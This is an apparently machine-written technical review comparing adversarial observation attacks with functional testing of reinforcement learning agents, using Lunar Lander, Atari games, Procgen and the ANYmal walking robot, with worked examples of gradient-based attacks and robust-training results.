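# How well adversarial input testing reveals faults in deployed reinforcement learning agents

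## The two kinds of test and what counts as a fault

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Such agents play games and control robots, and researchers are applying them to driving, traffic control and energy management.

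There are two broad ways to test an agent before relying on it. An observation attack feeds the agent false or distorted inputs chosen to make it fail. Functional testing keeps the inputs truthful, puts the agent in some situation and checks whether it does its job. What counts as a fault partly determines whether the two methods find the same failures, and whether either finds the failures that matter once the agent is in use.

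### How an agent works

One example is Lunar Lander, a game in Gymnasium, a public collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, a simulated spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad.

The *state* is the full, true condition of the simulated world, including the craft's motion, the ground and any wind. The agent receives only an *observation* of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of turning, and two that show whether each leg touches the ground. The observation does not include wind. At each step the agent picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the right engine, or fire the main engine.

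The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An *episode* is one run from the starting push until the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. According to the documentation, an episode is a solution if its return is at least 200.

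The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In modern agents it is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, often with later rewards discounted. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), writes the return as Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training has normally stopped before testing starts, so the tester is examining a fixed rule.

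Agents are harder to test than, say, an image classifier because each action changes what the agent observes next. If a lander fires its engine late, it will be lower and falling faster at the next step. The agent may then recover or make things worse, and a tester has to run the episode to find out which.

### Failures and faults

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of the error. For the lander, the crash is the failure, the excessive speed ten metres above the ground is the error, and the fault is whatever in the policy left the engine off. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it.

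Programmers can often trace a failure in ordinary software to a faulty line, but a neural network has no such line, so testers infer the fault from a pattern of failures. In *Gimitest*, a paper on a tool for testing trained policies, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly available lander policy from many random starting pushes. They found it especially unsafe when the push drove the craft down and to the right. These failures seem to come from one fault, although the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

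One way to check is to keep the suspected trigger and vary everything else. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for software agents, and its definitions do not depend on how the agent was trained. It describes a failure mode as an error that several failures share. It builds a "sibling" of the failing task, with the same trigger in a different context, and runs the same agent on it to see whether the error comes back. For the lander, a sibling would have the same rightward push over different ground.

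Published fault counts therefore need careful reading. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) defines a fault as a problem in the policy that may lead to failure, but it also labels each bad episode a faulty episode and compares testing methods by how many of those they find. Hundreds of faults counted this way may all come from one defect.

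Zolfagharian and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of fault. A *functional fault* occurs when the episode reaches a state that breaks a requirement, regardless of the return. A *reward fault* occurs when the return falls to or below a set threshold. In their example, a driverless car commits a functional fault if it runs a stop sign and a reward fault if it arrives an hour late. A functional fault can make a reward fault less likely, since a car that runs stop signs arrives sooner and may earn a higher return.

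A crash of the lander is a functional fault. Suppose instead that the craft lands gently on the pad after 400 unnecessary frames of main-engine fire. The landing is safe, but those frames lose 120 points, enough to lower a score of 240 to 120, well under the 200 that counts as a solution. Testers often judge an attack by how much it reduces return, but a large reduction can mean either a wrecked craft or a wasteful one. A high return is also weak evidence of safety if the reward puts too much weight on speed. Gross and colleagues describe a lander that hits the surface too hard because its reward favours fast landings.

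### Test cases, oracles and valid tests

A functional test needs a situation and a rule for judging the outcome. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a test case as the starting configuration of the environment, and they change nothing after the agent's first action. For the lander, a test case consists of the initial sideways and vertical forces on the craft, each between −1500 and 1500.

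The *oracle* is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, and two testing methods with different oracles can classify the same runs differently. Lin and colleagues require a safe landing on the pad. Gross and colleagues count a failure only if the lander crashes or disappears from view, so a soft landing beside the pad fails only under the first rule. A threshold of 200 points would lead to a third classification of the same runs.

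Some tests are impossible for any agent to pass. If the craft starts with too little fuel to stop, its crash does not show that the policy is faulty. Lin and colleagues call a test case *valid* if and only if some feasible sequence of actions passes it. They confirmed that the hardest cases in their range can be solved and published three agents that other researchers can use to check this.

Checking validity is difficult in general because it seems to require knowing the best possible behaviour. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) counts a starting state as a bug if the agent is more likely to fail there than the best possible policy would be. It detects such bugs without knowing that policy, by comparing a hard case with an easier version of it. Suppose the agent lands safely with 40 units of fuel but crashes from the same start with 60. If the simulated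 fuel has no weight, the extra 20 units cannot make the task harder, since the agent could leave them unused. A safe landing with 60 units must then be possible, so the agent could have avoided the crash.

The same standard applies to attacks, though people apply it less often. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover if an attacker wipes out its observation in open country, but if this happens on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. They therefore weaken the attack wherever the situation is critical, so that an agent adapted to the attack could still earn a set fraction of the return at stake.

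A false altimeter on the lander can be a fair test by this standard, because a pilot who knows the starting height and keeps track of the true speed can work out the real altitude. If every reading is false, the pilot has no accurate information to use. A crash then suggests a fault in the craft's design, perhaps the lack of a backup sensor, more than a fault in the policy.

### The lander under both tests

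Gross and colleagues use a landing spacecraft to illustrate both kinds of test. In their attack, the altitude reading is too high, so the agent fires its engine late and hits the ground. In their scenario test, the craft starts high up with limited fuel and its readings are accurate. The standard game has unlimited fuel, so the scenario test requires a modified version. That version should include a fuel gauge, because otherwise the agent's readings would be accurate but omit the fuel level, which it needs to land safely.

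*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack formally. The attacker replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), and the agent chooses its action from ν(s). The environment then applies that action to the true state s. The attacker must pick ν(s) from a limited set of states near s, such as those within the sensor's error range, because the problem becomes trivial if any state is allowed.

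Suppose the craft needs 20 metres to brake from its usual speed and the policy starts the burn at 22. If the altimeter reads 5 metres too high, the burn starts at a true height of 17 metres and the craft is still moving when it reaches the ground. The policy did what would have been right at 22 metres, but a modest error in one input turned a safe landing into a crash. The test has exposed the policy's *sensitivity* to that error. In the low-fuel test the readings are correct, so if the agent hovers until the tank is empty, the fault is in its choice.

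An agent can have either of these two properties without the other. Zhang and colleagues built a toy world with three states in which the best policy under truthful observation earns nothing once an attacker changes what the agent sees, while a policy that acts at random still earns something. Functional tests would have found no fault in the best policy. The attacker in this example can make one state look like an entirely different one, so the example shows what is possible, not what is common under tight limits. A lander that never fires its engines illustrates the opposite case, since no false reading can change its behaviour but it crashes every time. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the strongest attack can reduce a policy's return by at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities that an allowed distortion can cause. That change is zero for the lander,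 so an attack cannot reduce its return.

An attack test therefore needs a control. Before blaming a crash on false altimeter readings, the tester should run the agent from the same starting state with true readings and confirm that the craft lands.

One defect can still produce both failures. Suppose the policy relies almost entirely on altitude and little on speed, so it always starts braking at the same height. A false altitude reading then causes a crash, because the other readings don't correct for it. When the readings are true and the descent is slow, the same policy brakes much too early and uses engine power the rest of the way down. This loses points if the tank is full, which is a reward fault at worst, but if the tank is nearly empty, the engine cuts out in mid-air. Training the agent to use its speed reading properly should fix both problems.

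Other defects show up in only one of the tests, and some improve the agent's performance on the other. A policy that brakes at the last possible moment is fragile when the altimeter reading is false. But it also uses less fuel, because the engine spends less time holding the craft up against gravity, so it may do very well when fuel is short. A developer who fixes the fragility by making the policy brake earlier could introduce a new failure when fuel is low.

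There is some early evidence for shared defects. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to change their actions less when observations shift slightly, and in several environments those agents also performed better with no attacker present. The training may have removed faults that were already hurting the agents, or it may have helped by making learning steadier in general. We can't tell from a higher average return which failures went away.

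Zolfagharian and colleagues are more sceptical of attacks. They object that attacks lead to unrealistic states and episodes, and that attacks test robustness when the tester wants to know whether the agent meets its requirements. The second objection describes attacks accurately, but whether the first holds depends on the attack. When only the observation is false, the craft still obeys the simulator's physics, so it could physically reach every true state in the episode. However, the episode lacks consistency with the policy, another property that Zolfagharian and colleagues define, because at some true states the agent took an action that it would not have taken had it seen them correctly. Whether that makes the episode irrelevant depends on how often real sensors are wrong in a similar way.

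### Forms in between

Many tests fall between giving an agent a false altimeter reading and starting it with little fuel. They differ in whether the agent's readings are true and whether someone chose the difficulty to make the agent fail.

| Test | Readings | True situation | What sets the difficulty | On the lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation attack | False | Ordinary | A search for harmful errors | Altimeter reads high just before braking |
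| Random sensor noise | False | Ordinary | Chance | Altimeter reading jitters |
| Changed surroundings | True | Altered physics or terrain | The tester or chance | Stronger gravity, gusts of wind |
| Hostile opponent | True | An opponent keeps altering it | An opponent that gains when the agent fails | A second craft blocks the pad |
| Adversarial scenario search | True | Unusual start | A search for failing starts | The one push that the agent handles worst |
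| Scenario test | True | Chosen start | The tester | Low fuel |

Sensor noise is the closest thing to an attack that occurs without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. An agent in the real world will receive false inputs of some kind, so using them in a test doesn't by itself make the test artificial.

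Functional testing ordinarily changes the agent's surroundings. In Lunar Lander, the tester can do this through the settings, by changing gravity from its default of −10 to nearly −12 or by switching on wind. Wind can make the distinction between the two kinds of test less clear, because it does not appear in the eight readings and the agent has to infer it from how the craft drifts.

Opponents are an unusual case because their actions change the environment, and therefore what the agent observes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) contrasts them with attacks on Atari video games, which alter the pixels without moving any object in the game. A clever opponent can thus present the agent with inputs as strange as an attacker's, even though they all accurately reflect the environment.

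Gross and colleagues argue that adversarial distortions, though structured, expose the same type of vulnerability as random noise, namely the model's sensitivity to particular inputs, and they treat random noise as a special kind of attack. They do not test this claim. Their attack experiment uses Mountain Car, a game about driving a weak car up a hill, while their search for starting states from which the agent fails uses Lunar Lander, so no agent undergoes both tests.

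The claim could mean that noise and attacks exploit the same underlying weakness, which is plausible, or that they find the same failures, which is much less obvious. Suppose that one direction of input error is the harmful one. An attack can put its whole budget into that direction, but a random error of the same overall size, spread over n inputs, typically has only about 1/√n of its length there. That is roughly a third for the lander's eight readings and one hundredth for an image of 10,000 pixels. Noise could therefore miss a weakness in an image-based agent that an attack would find at once. Experiments that test the same agent with both can settle how much this matters.

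### Three sets of failures

The two kinds of test can be compared using three sets of failures for the same agent. Let A be the failures that observation attacks produce, F the failures that functional tests find with truthful inputs, and O the failures that occur in operation. The share of A that is also in O measures how far attack findings matter in practice, while the share of O that is also in A measures how many real failures attack testing would have caught in advance. Adding attacks to functional tests lets a developer catch the failures in O that are in A but not in F.

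Deciding when two failures are the same is harder. A functional failure is a starting condition from which the agent fails, and an attack failure is a starting condition together with a distortion. With the control run described above, an attack failure counts only if the agent passes from the same starting condition with true readings. In a deterministic simulator, A and F therefore cannot share a starting condition, even if the same fault causes failures in both. Any overlap has to be found in similar situations, similar wrong actions or a common cause.

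O takes frequency into account. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, study classifiers, but their point also applies to reinforcement learning. They object that attack-based testing ignores the *operational profile*, the probability of each input in actual use, and so may devote effort to failures that are unrealistic or that users will hardly ever meet. They cite an older finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software systems would each take some 5,000 years of normal use to appear. They also concede that sampling tests faithfully from the operational profile is an inefficient way to find bugs, so they want to combine the profile with the search methods that attacks use.

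This criticism also applies to functional tests. The lander agent that Lin and colleagues tested failed in 164 of 100,000 random starts, about one in 600. They had picked it for its low failure rate and set the range of starting pushes themselves. In deployment, the failure rate could be far lower or far higher, depending on how often hard pushes occur.

Zhao and colleagues leave malicious attackers out of their scheme because a probability distribution models an attacker's behavior poorly. This omission matters little for an agent that nobody wants to harm. If someone does want the agent to fail, they can introduce a distortion that would never arise by accident, even on the first day of use, and the failure it causes then belongs to O as well as to A.

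## Atari games: worst-case pixel changes and ordinary image changes

Researchers first tested attacks on trained reinforcement learning agents in Atari video games. The agent observes the screen itself, so an attacker can change thousands of pixels instead of the lander's eight readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues gave their agents the last four screens in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A tester can also blur, brighten or rotate a screen without knowing anything about the agent, and can then compare worst-case changes with ordinary ones.

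### Computing an attack

A policy network for Atari gives each action a score. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the score is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward after that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The attacker looks for a small change to the image that gives a different action the highest score. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute its gradient, which shows how the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter.

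The fast gradient sign method comes from work on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues adapted it to policies as follows:

1. Run the network on the true picture x and note the top-scoring action.
2. Treat that action as the correct answer and define a loss J, which grows as the network puts less probability on it.
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to every pixel.
4. Brighten each pixel by ε if that raises the loss and darken it by ε otherwise: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

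The agent then acts on x′, and the attacker starts again with the next frame. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the picture usually leaves its choice the same and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities, but only for calculating the attack.

Huang and colleagues found that an attack budget, ε, of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. An ordinary image file stores 256 grey levels, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the image is saved. No screen or camera could deliver it, so the attacker would have to alter numbers inside the agent's software. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1/255, or one grey level, in their Atari experiments. Other budgets limit the total change and let the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. In Pong, a simple table tennis game,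 one such attack added a fake ball below the real one.

A policy with four pixels and two actions, up and down, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the score for up minus the score for down is

d = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄,

and the picture is (0.30, 0.60, 0.50, 0.55). Then d = 0.45 and the agent moves up. To lower d, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two. Each change of ε lowers d by (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)ε = 9ε, so any budget above 0.05 reverses the decision. With ε = 0.06, d falls to −0.09 and the agent moves down.

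Darkening the whole picture evenly lowers d by only 3 times the change, because the positive and negative weights partly cancel. The decision therefore flips at a change of 0.15 instead of 0.05. With more pixels and weights of both signs, the cancellation typically gets stronger, so the attack's advantage over even darkening grows, as does its advantage over random noise.

The fast gradient method fixes the budget and looks for harm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned this around and looked for the smallest change δ that makes an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Their attack minimizes

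‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and f is positive until the wrong answer wins. If c is too small, the attack leaves the picture almost alone and fails. If c is too large, it succeeds with a needlessly big change. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried 20 values of c by binary search, with 10,000 optimization steps for each, while keeping every pixel between black and white. For an agent, the wrong answer is simply any action other than the usual one.

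In the four-pixel example, the smallest change by straight-line distance is (−0.072, +0.036, −0.036, +0.018), plus a tiny amount to break the tie. Its length is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the fast gradient attack at the same tipping point. But its largest change to any one pixel is 0.072, compared with 0.05 for the fast gradient attack. Which attack counts as smaller depends on the measure, and this becomes important when the alternative is a blur or a rotation.

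Both methods are designed to change the agent's action, but a changed action can be harmless. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that some agents scored slightly higher under attack. They used projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps within the budget instead of one large one.

### Attacks against blur, brightness and rotation

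Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with six ordinary image changes in five Atari games: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees, a shift of a pixel or two, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts. The agents were double deep Q-networks, a DQN variant that corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values. Each result is an average over ten independent runs.

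Scores differ widely between games, so Korkmaz converted them into a normalized impact:

impact = (normal score − score with altered screens) / (normal score − lowest possible score).

Impact measures how much a change to the image lowers the agent's score, from 0 for no loss to 1 for the lowest score the game allows. In JamesBond, the agent's normal score was about 520, calculated from the published figures. The worst-case pixel attack cut it to 285, an impact of 0.45, while a change in brightness and contrast cut it to 45, an impact of 0.91.

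| Change to the screen | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 | 0.928 | 0.567 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.663 |
| Blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.589 |
| Rotation | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.581 |
| Shift | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.962 | 0.803 | 0.578 |
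| Perspective | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.624 |

Ordinary image changes did more damage than worst-case pixel changes in 24 of the 30 comparisons, but most of the margins are tiny. In BankHeist, Pong and Riverraid, almost all the changes ruined the agent's performance. In TimePilot, the gaps are smaller than the standard errors. The difference is large only in JamesBond, where the impact of the worst-case attack has a standard error of 0.231.

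Comparing the damage from the attack and from ordinary changes also requires comparing how much each alters the picture. Korkmaz measured this with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed by passing the original and altered pictures through a trained image network and comparing the network's internal activity at several layers. Identical pictures have distance 0, and earlier research had found that the measure tracks human judgements of similarity. By this measure, 27 of the 30 ordinary changes were smaller than the attack in the same game. In JamesBond, for example, the distance was 0.011 for the brightness and contrast change, compared with 0.262 for the attack.

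The ordering can look quite different when the changes are measured in pixel values. The JamesBond setting multiplies each pixel by 0.9 and adds 20, which makes black areas 20 grey levels lighter, 20 times the budget that Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker. The experiment is good evidence that changes a person would barely notice could ruin these agents' performance without any optimization against the network, but it is weaker evidence about which directions in pixel space are the most dangerous.

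Some of the settings may also have made the games unplayable. In Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If pixels run from 0 to 255, everything darker than about 115 turns black, including any objects in that range. The blur in Pong replaces each pixel with the median of a three-by-three block, which deletes anything that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels. Pong's ball is only a pixel or two across on an 84-by-84 screen, so a blur applied at that stage could erase it. The test would then be invalid, because no policy can return a ball that is missing from its input. The blur's low perceptual distance, 0.035, doesn't rule this out, since one missing ball hardly affects an average over the whole screen.

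The word "ordinary" also needs care, because Korkmaz used different settings for each game, from a mild lightening in JamesBond to the drastic one in Riverraid. Choosing a setting because it hurts the agent is already a simple kind of search, though it takes far less computation than creating a new attack for every frame.

### Agents trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training prepares an agent for attacks while it is learning, most simply by mixing attacked pictures into the training data. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported early results for Pong, where retraining on fast gradient attacks made the agent more resilient. This method was not enough against stronger attacks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent with half its frames under attack, it still lost every point under a ten-step attack, and it played worse than an ordinary agent when there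 was no attack.

Zhang and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training objective. Their method has become known as SA-DDQN, for state-adversarial double deep Q-network. For each state s with top action a\*, the penalty is

max { max over ŝ and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c },

where ŝ ranges over every picture within the budget. Training thus looks for the distortion that brings a rival action closest to the top action, or furthest above it, and widens the gap until the top action leads by the small margin c. Under attacks of one grey level, an ordinary agent's BankHeist score fell from 1,308 to 56, while an SA-DDQN agent's went from 1,235 to 1,232. For 98.4% of that agent's actions, Zhang and colleagues could prove that no attack within the budget would change the choice. In RoadRunner, a chase game, they could do so for only 47.5%.

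Oikarinen and colleagues developed a related method, RADIAL. It passes the lowest and highest permitted values of each pixel through the network, layer by layer, to compute a range that must contain each action's Q-value under any allowed attack. If the ranges of two actions overlap, an attack might reverse their ranking. RADIAL penalizes the overlap in proportion to how much worse the lower-ranked action is, so overlap between two equally good actions adds no penalty. Training allowed each pixel to change by only one grey level, but the protection often extended to larger changes. When attacks could change pixels by up to five levels in RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent scored 23,820, the SA-DDQN agent 3,350 and an ordinary DQN zero.

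Korkmaz argued that such training leaves agents weaker than ordinary ones against ordinary image changes. One test of the claim applied the settings from the earlier comparison to agents for BankHeist and Pong. It produced these impacts:

| Change | BankHeist, ordinary training | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary training | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
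| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These numbers don't support the claim. The settings were already strong enough to make the ordinary agents lose nearly everything, so another agent could not do much worse. The one striking difference is in the opposite direction, since blur in BankHeist hardly affected the SA-DDQN agent.

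A second experiment supports this. Korkmaz varied the strength of the artefacts, brightness, rotation and contrast. When the amount added to each pixel was between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent lost almost all of its performance, while the ordinary agent lost almost none. Ordinary training therefore did better over a wide range of milder settings.

Other measurements make the first half of this result less surprising. Uniform brightening by 3.1 levels is about three times the budget for which SA-DDQN trains. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an SA-DDQN agent for Pong still won every point under attacks of three levels but lost almost every point at five, so its resistance extended only a little beyond its training budget. The odd half is that one grey level of carefully placed change can ruin the ordinary agent, while 20 levels of uniform brightening cannot. The four-pixel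 example shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

The two experiments suggest that adversarial training shifted agents' vulnerability from one kind of image change to another. They don't establish that it makes agents less robust in general, because the effect depends on the type and strength of the change and, for blur in BankHeist, on which of the two training methods the developer used.

### The frequency account

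One explanation for the difference is based on spatial frequency. Any picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies make up detail that varies from one pixel to the next. Brightening every pixel equally adds a pattern with a frequency of zero, while an attack that brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour adds mostly high frequencies.

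Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, computed the smallest Carlini-Wagner changes that altered the actions of ordinary and SA-DDQN agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The changes that worked on the SA-DDQN agents were at lower frequencies. This suggests that training against tiny pixel changes teaches the network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad light and shade, which a brightness change disturbs. The 2023 analysis found that the attack strengthened high frequencies, compression weakened them, and brightness and perspective changes weakened low ones.

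The account fits the brightness result and the SA-DDQN agent's resistance to blur, because blur mostly removes detail that the agent would have learned to do without. But RADIAL trains against the same kind of attack, and its BankHeist agent collapsed under the same blur. A more direct test would be to train agents against low-frequency changes as well and see whether they are still sensitive to brightness.

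There is also evidence that many of the failures caused by attacks share a cause. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, took a harmful direction computed from a single frame and added it to every frame of another episode. Such directions often remained harmful in other frames, in several cases in other games, and also against adversarially trained agents. A fixed pattern like this also resembles a real sensor defect, such as a smudge on a lens, more closely than an attack that changes with every frame does.

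### Altered screens and new levels

A brightness change in these experiments is a false input, since only the agent's copy of the screen differs. For a robot working outdoors, dusk darkens the scene itself, so a test at dusk with an accurate camera would be a functional test. Nothing comparable happens in Pong, so Korkmaz compared two kinds of altered input, worst-case pixel changes and ordinary image changes. The comparison helps to show whether worst-case attacks can stand in for everyday image problems, but not whether either kind of change predicts failures on unaltered screens.

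Oikarinen and colleagues provide some evidence on that from Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on levels from the full range, nearly all of them new. Testing an agent on a new level with unaltered images is a functional test. They ran this test on agents trained ordinarily and agents trained with RADIAL, then repeated it with adversarially altered images.

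| Game | Ordinary training, new levels | RADIAL, new levels | Ordinary training, new levels under attack (5/255) | RADIAL, new levels under attack (5/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 26.09 | 26.08 | 8.51 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun | 6.65 | 6.66 | 3.36 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | 4.22 | 3.85 | 3.15 | 3.59 |

In FruitBot and CoinRun, RADIAL removed nearly all the damage from attacks and did not change the average score on new levels without attacks. In Jumper, the ordinary agent averaged 8.69 on its training levels but 4.22 across the full range of levels, a serious functional weakness that RADIAL training did not repair. In these games, at least, sensitivity to pixel changes and trouble with unfamiliar levels seem to be separate faults. The averages could still hide some overlap, since the two agents may have failed on different levels. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their method does not cover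 changes in the environment, and they left changes in brightness and contrast to future work.

### Attack strength and defences in 2026

The 2023 comparison dates from a period when researchers commonly judged a defence by a handful of attacks, which can be badly misleading. Oikarinen and colleagues trained one ordinary agent with a method called A3C, and it won every point in Pong under a ten-step attack of one grey level. They also calculated what would happen if the agent took the worst action that their mathematical bounds could not rule out at each step. In that calculation, it lost every point. The bounds are loose and may include actions that no real attack could cause, so the agent's true worst-case result lies somewhere between winning and losing every point.

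*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agents, attacks and defences on Lunar Lander and a motorway driving game. Extra steps did not always make an attack stronger. Averaged over several attack budgets, a DQN lander kept 79% of its normal return under the one-step fast gradient attack and 85% under the ten-step version. A lander with continuous engine control, trained with SAC, kept 97% under the one-step attack and 59% under the ten-step version. A third, poorly trained lander scored higher under attack than without it.

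Several defences did more harm than the attacks. Mohan and colleagues tried one filter that clips unusual readings and another that replaces suspicious readings with earlier ones. Either filter made the DQN lander's return negative. Both distort true readings badly enough to cause this without an attacker, so an ordinary functional test of the defended agent would reveal the problem. Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence, and it raised the SAC lander's result under the ten-step attack from 59% to 75%.

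In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou re-examined attackers that are neural networks trained to harm a particular agent, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The strength of such an attacker depends on its training settings. Earlier studies typically tried 30 to 200 attackers, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328 against each agent, on simulated robots. They also compared 432 settings for one type of attacker and listed the strongest 5% against each of six defences. The lists overlapped little, so settings that defeat one agent may be nearly useless against another.

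The larger search found some severe failures. A walking robot trained with a version of the SA-DDQN penalty scored 6,129 normally and 401 against its strongest attacker. Another robot trained with the same penalty did much better, with its score falling from 4,903 to 3,796. Average scores hid some of these weaknesses. In one comparison, the agent with the best mean and median scores across attackers scored almost nothing against some of them.

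The failures that an attack test finds are therefore a minimum, and a harder search can find more. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's action, not for the action that loses the most points. Its impact of 0.451 on JamesBond may be well below what an attacker tuned to that agent could achieve, so it is uncertain whether brightness changes do more damage than attacks in general.

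Neither 2026 benchmark repeats the comparison with ordinary image changes. Both use agents whose inputs are short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, so changes like blurring and rotation don't apply. A convincing repeat would need agents that work from images, attackers tuned to each agent, and altered screens on which a person could still play the game.

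## Walking robots: attacks kept within realistic limits

Some of the pixel changes that ruined Atari scores were too small for any camera to produce. On a robot, a tester can measure the range of the sensors' actual errors and keep the attack within it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024).

They attacked two controllers, the roboticists' term for policies that move a robot. Both are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The simple controller senses only the robot's own body and has no memory. The competition controller, designed by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, also receives 208 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground and has a memory of earlier observations. A team called CERBERUS used it in the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's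 research agency, and won the final in September 2021. The robots had to search underground courses through dust, smoke, darkness and mud, as Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) recount in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*.

### What the attacker may change

The attacker is a second neural network. It receives the same observations as the controller and outputs a new disturbance at every control step, 50 times a second. Against the competition controller, it had these limits:

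| What the attacker changes | Largest value | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw | 3° of error in each | Errors in the software that estimates orientation |
| Commanded velocity | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and 0.5 rad/s turning | Hazardous steering by an operator |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | Stumbling and slipping |

Each value can change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so a swing from one extreme to the other takes at least 0.4 seconds.

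To choose the limit on orientation errors, Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own estimate with motion-capture measurements while it walked on flat indoor ground. The error peaked at almost 3°. Such errors grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot. The attacker leaves the joint-angle readings unchanged because modern joint sensors are nearly exact. It also leaves the height measurements unchanged because, although they are probably vulnerable, this kind of attacker may work poorly with so many values at once.

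Only the orientation error is a false input. A steering command is a real instruction to the robot, and a force on a foot changes the robot's actual situation. The full attack therefore combines an observation attack with a search for difficult situations.

### Rewarding falls instead of low return

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker too. Its objective is to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ(−aliveₜ + auxₜ) ] − λ · ∏ᵢ ‖θᵢ‖∞.

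Here aliveₜ is 1 until the robot fails, so the attacker loses a point for every step the robot stays up. Early in training the robot may never fall, which would leave the attacker with nothing to learn from. The auxiliary term auxₜ therefore gives partial credit for tilting the body, shaking it or driving the joint motors past their torque limits. The last term penalizes abrupt attacks.

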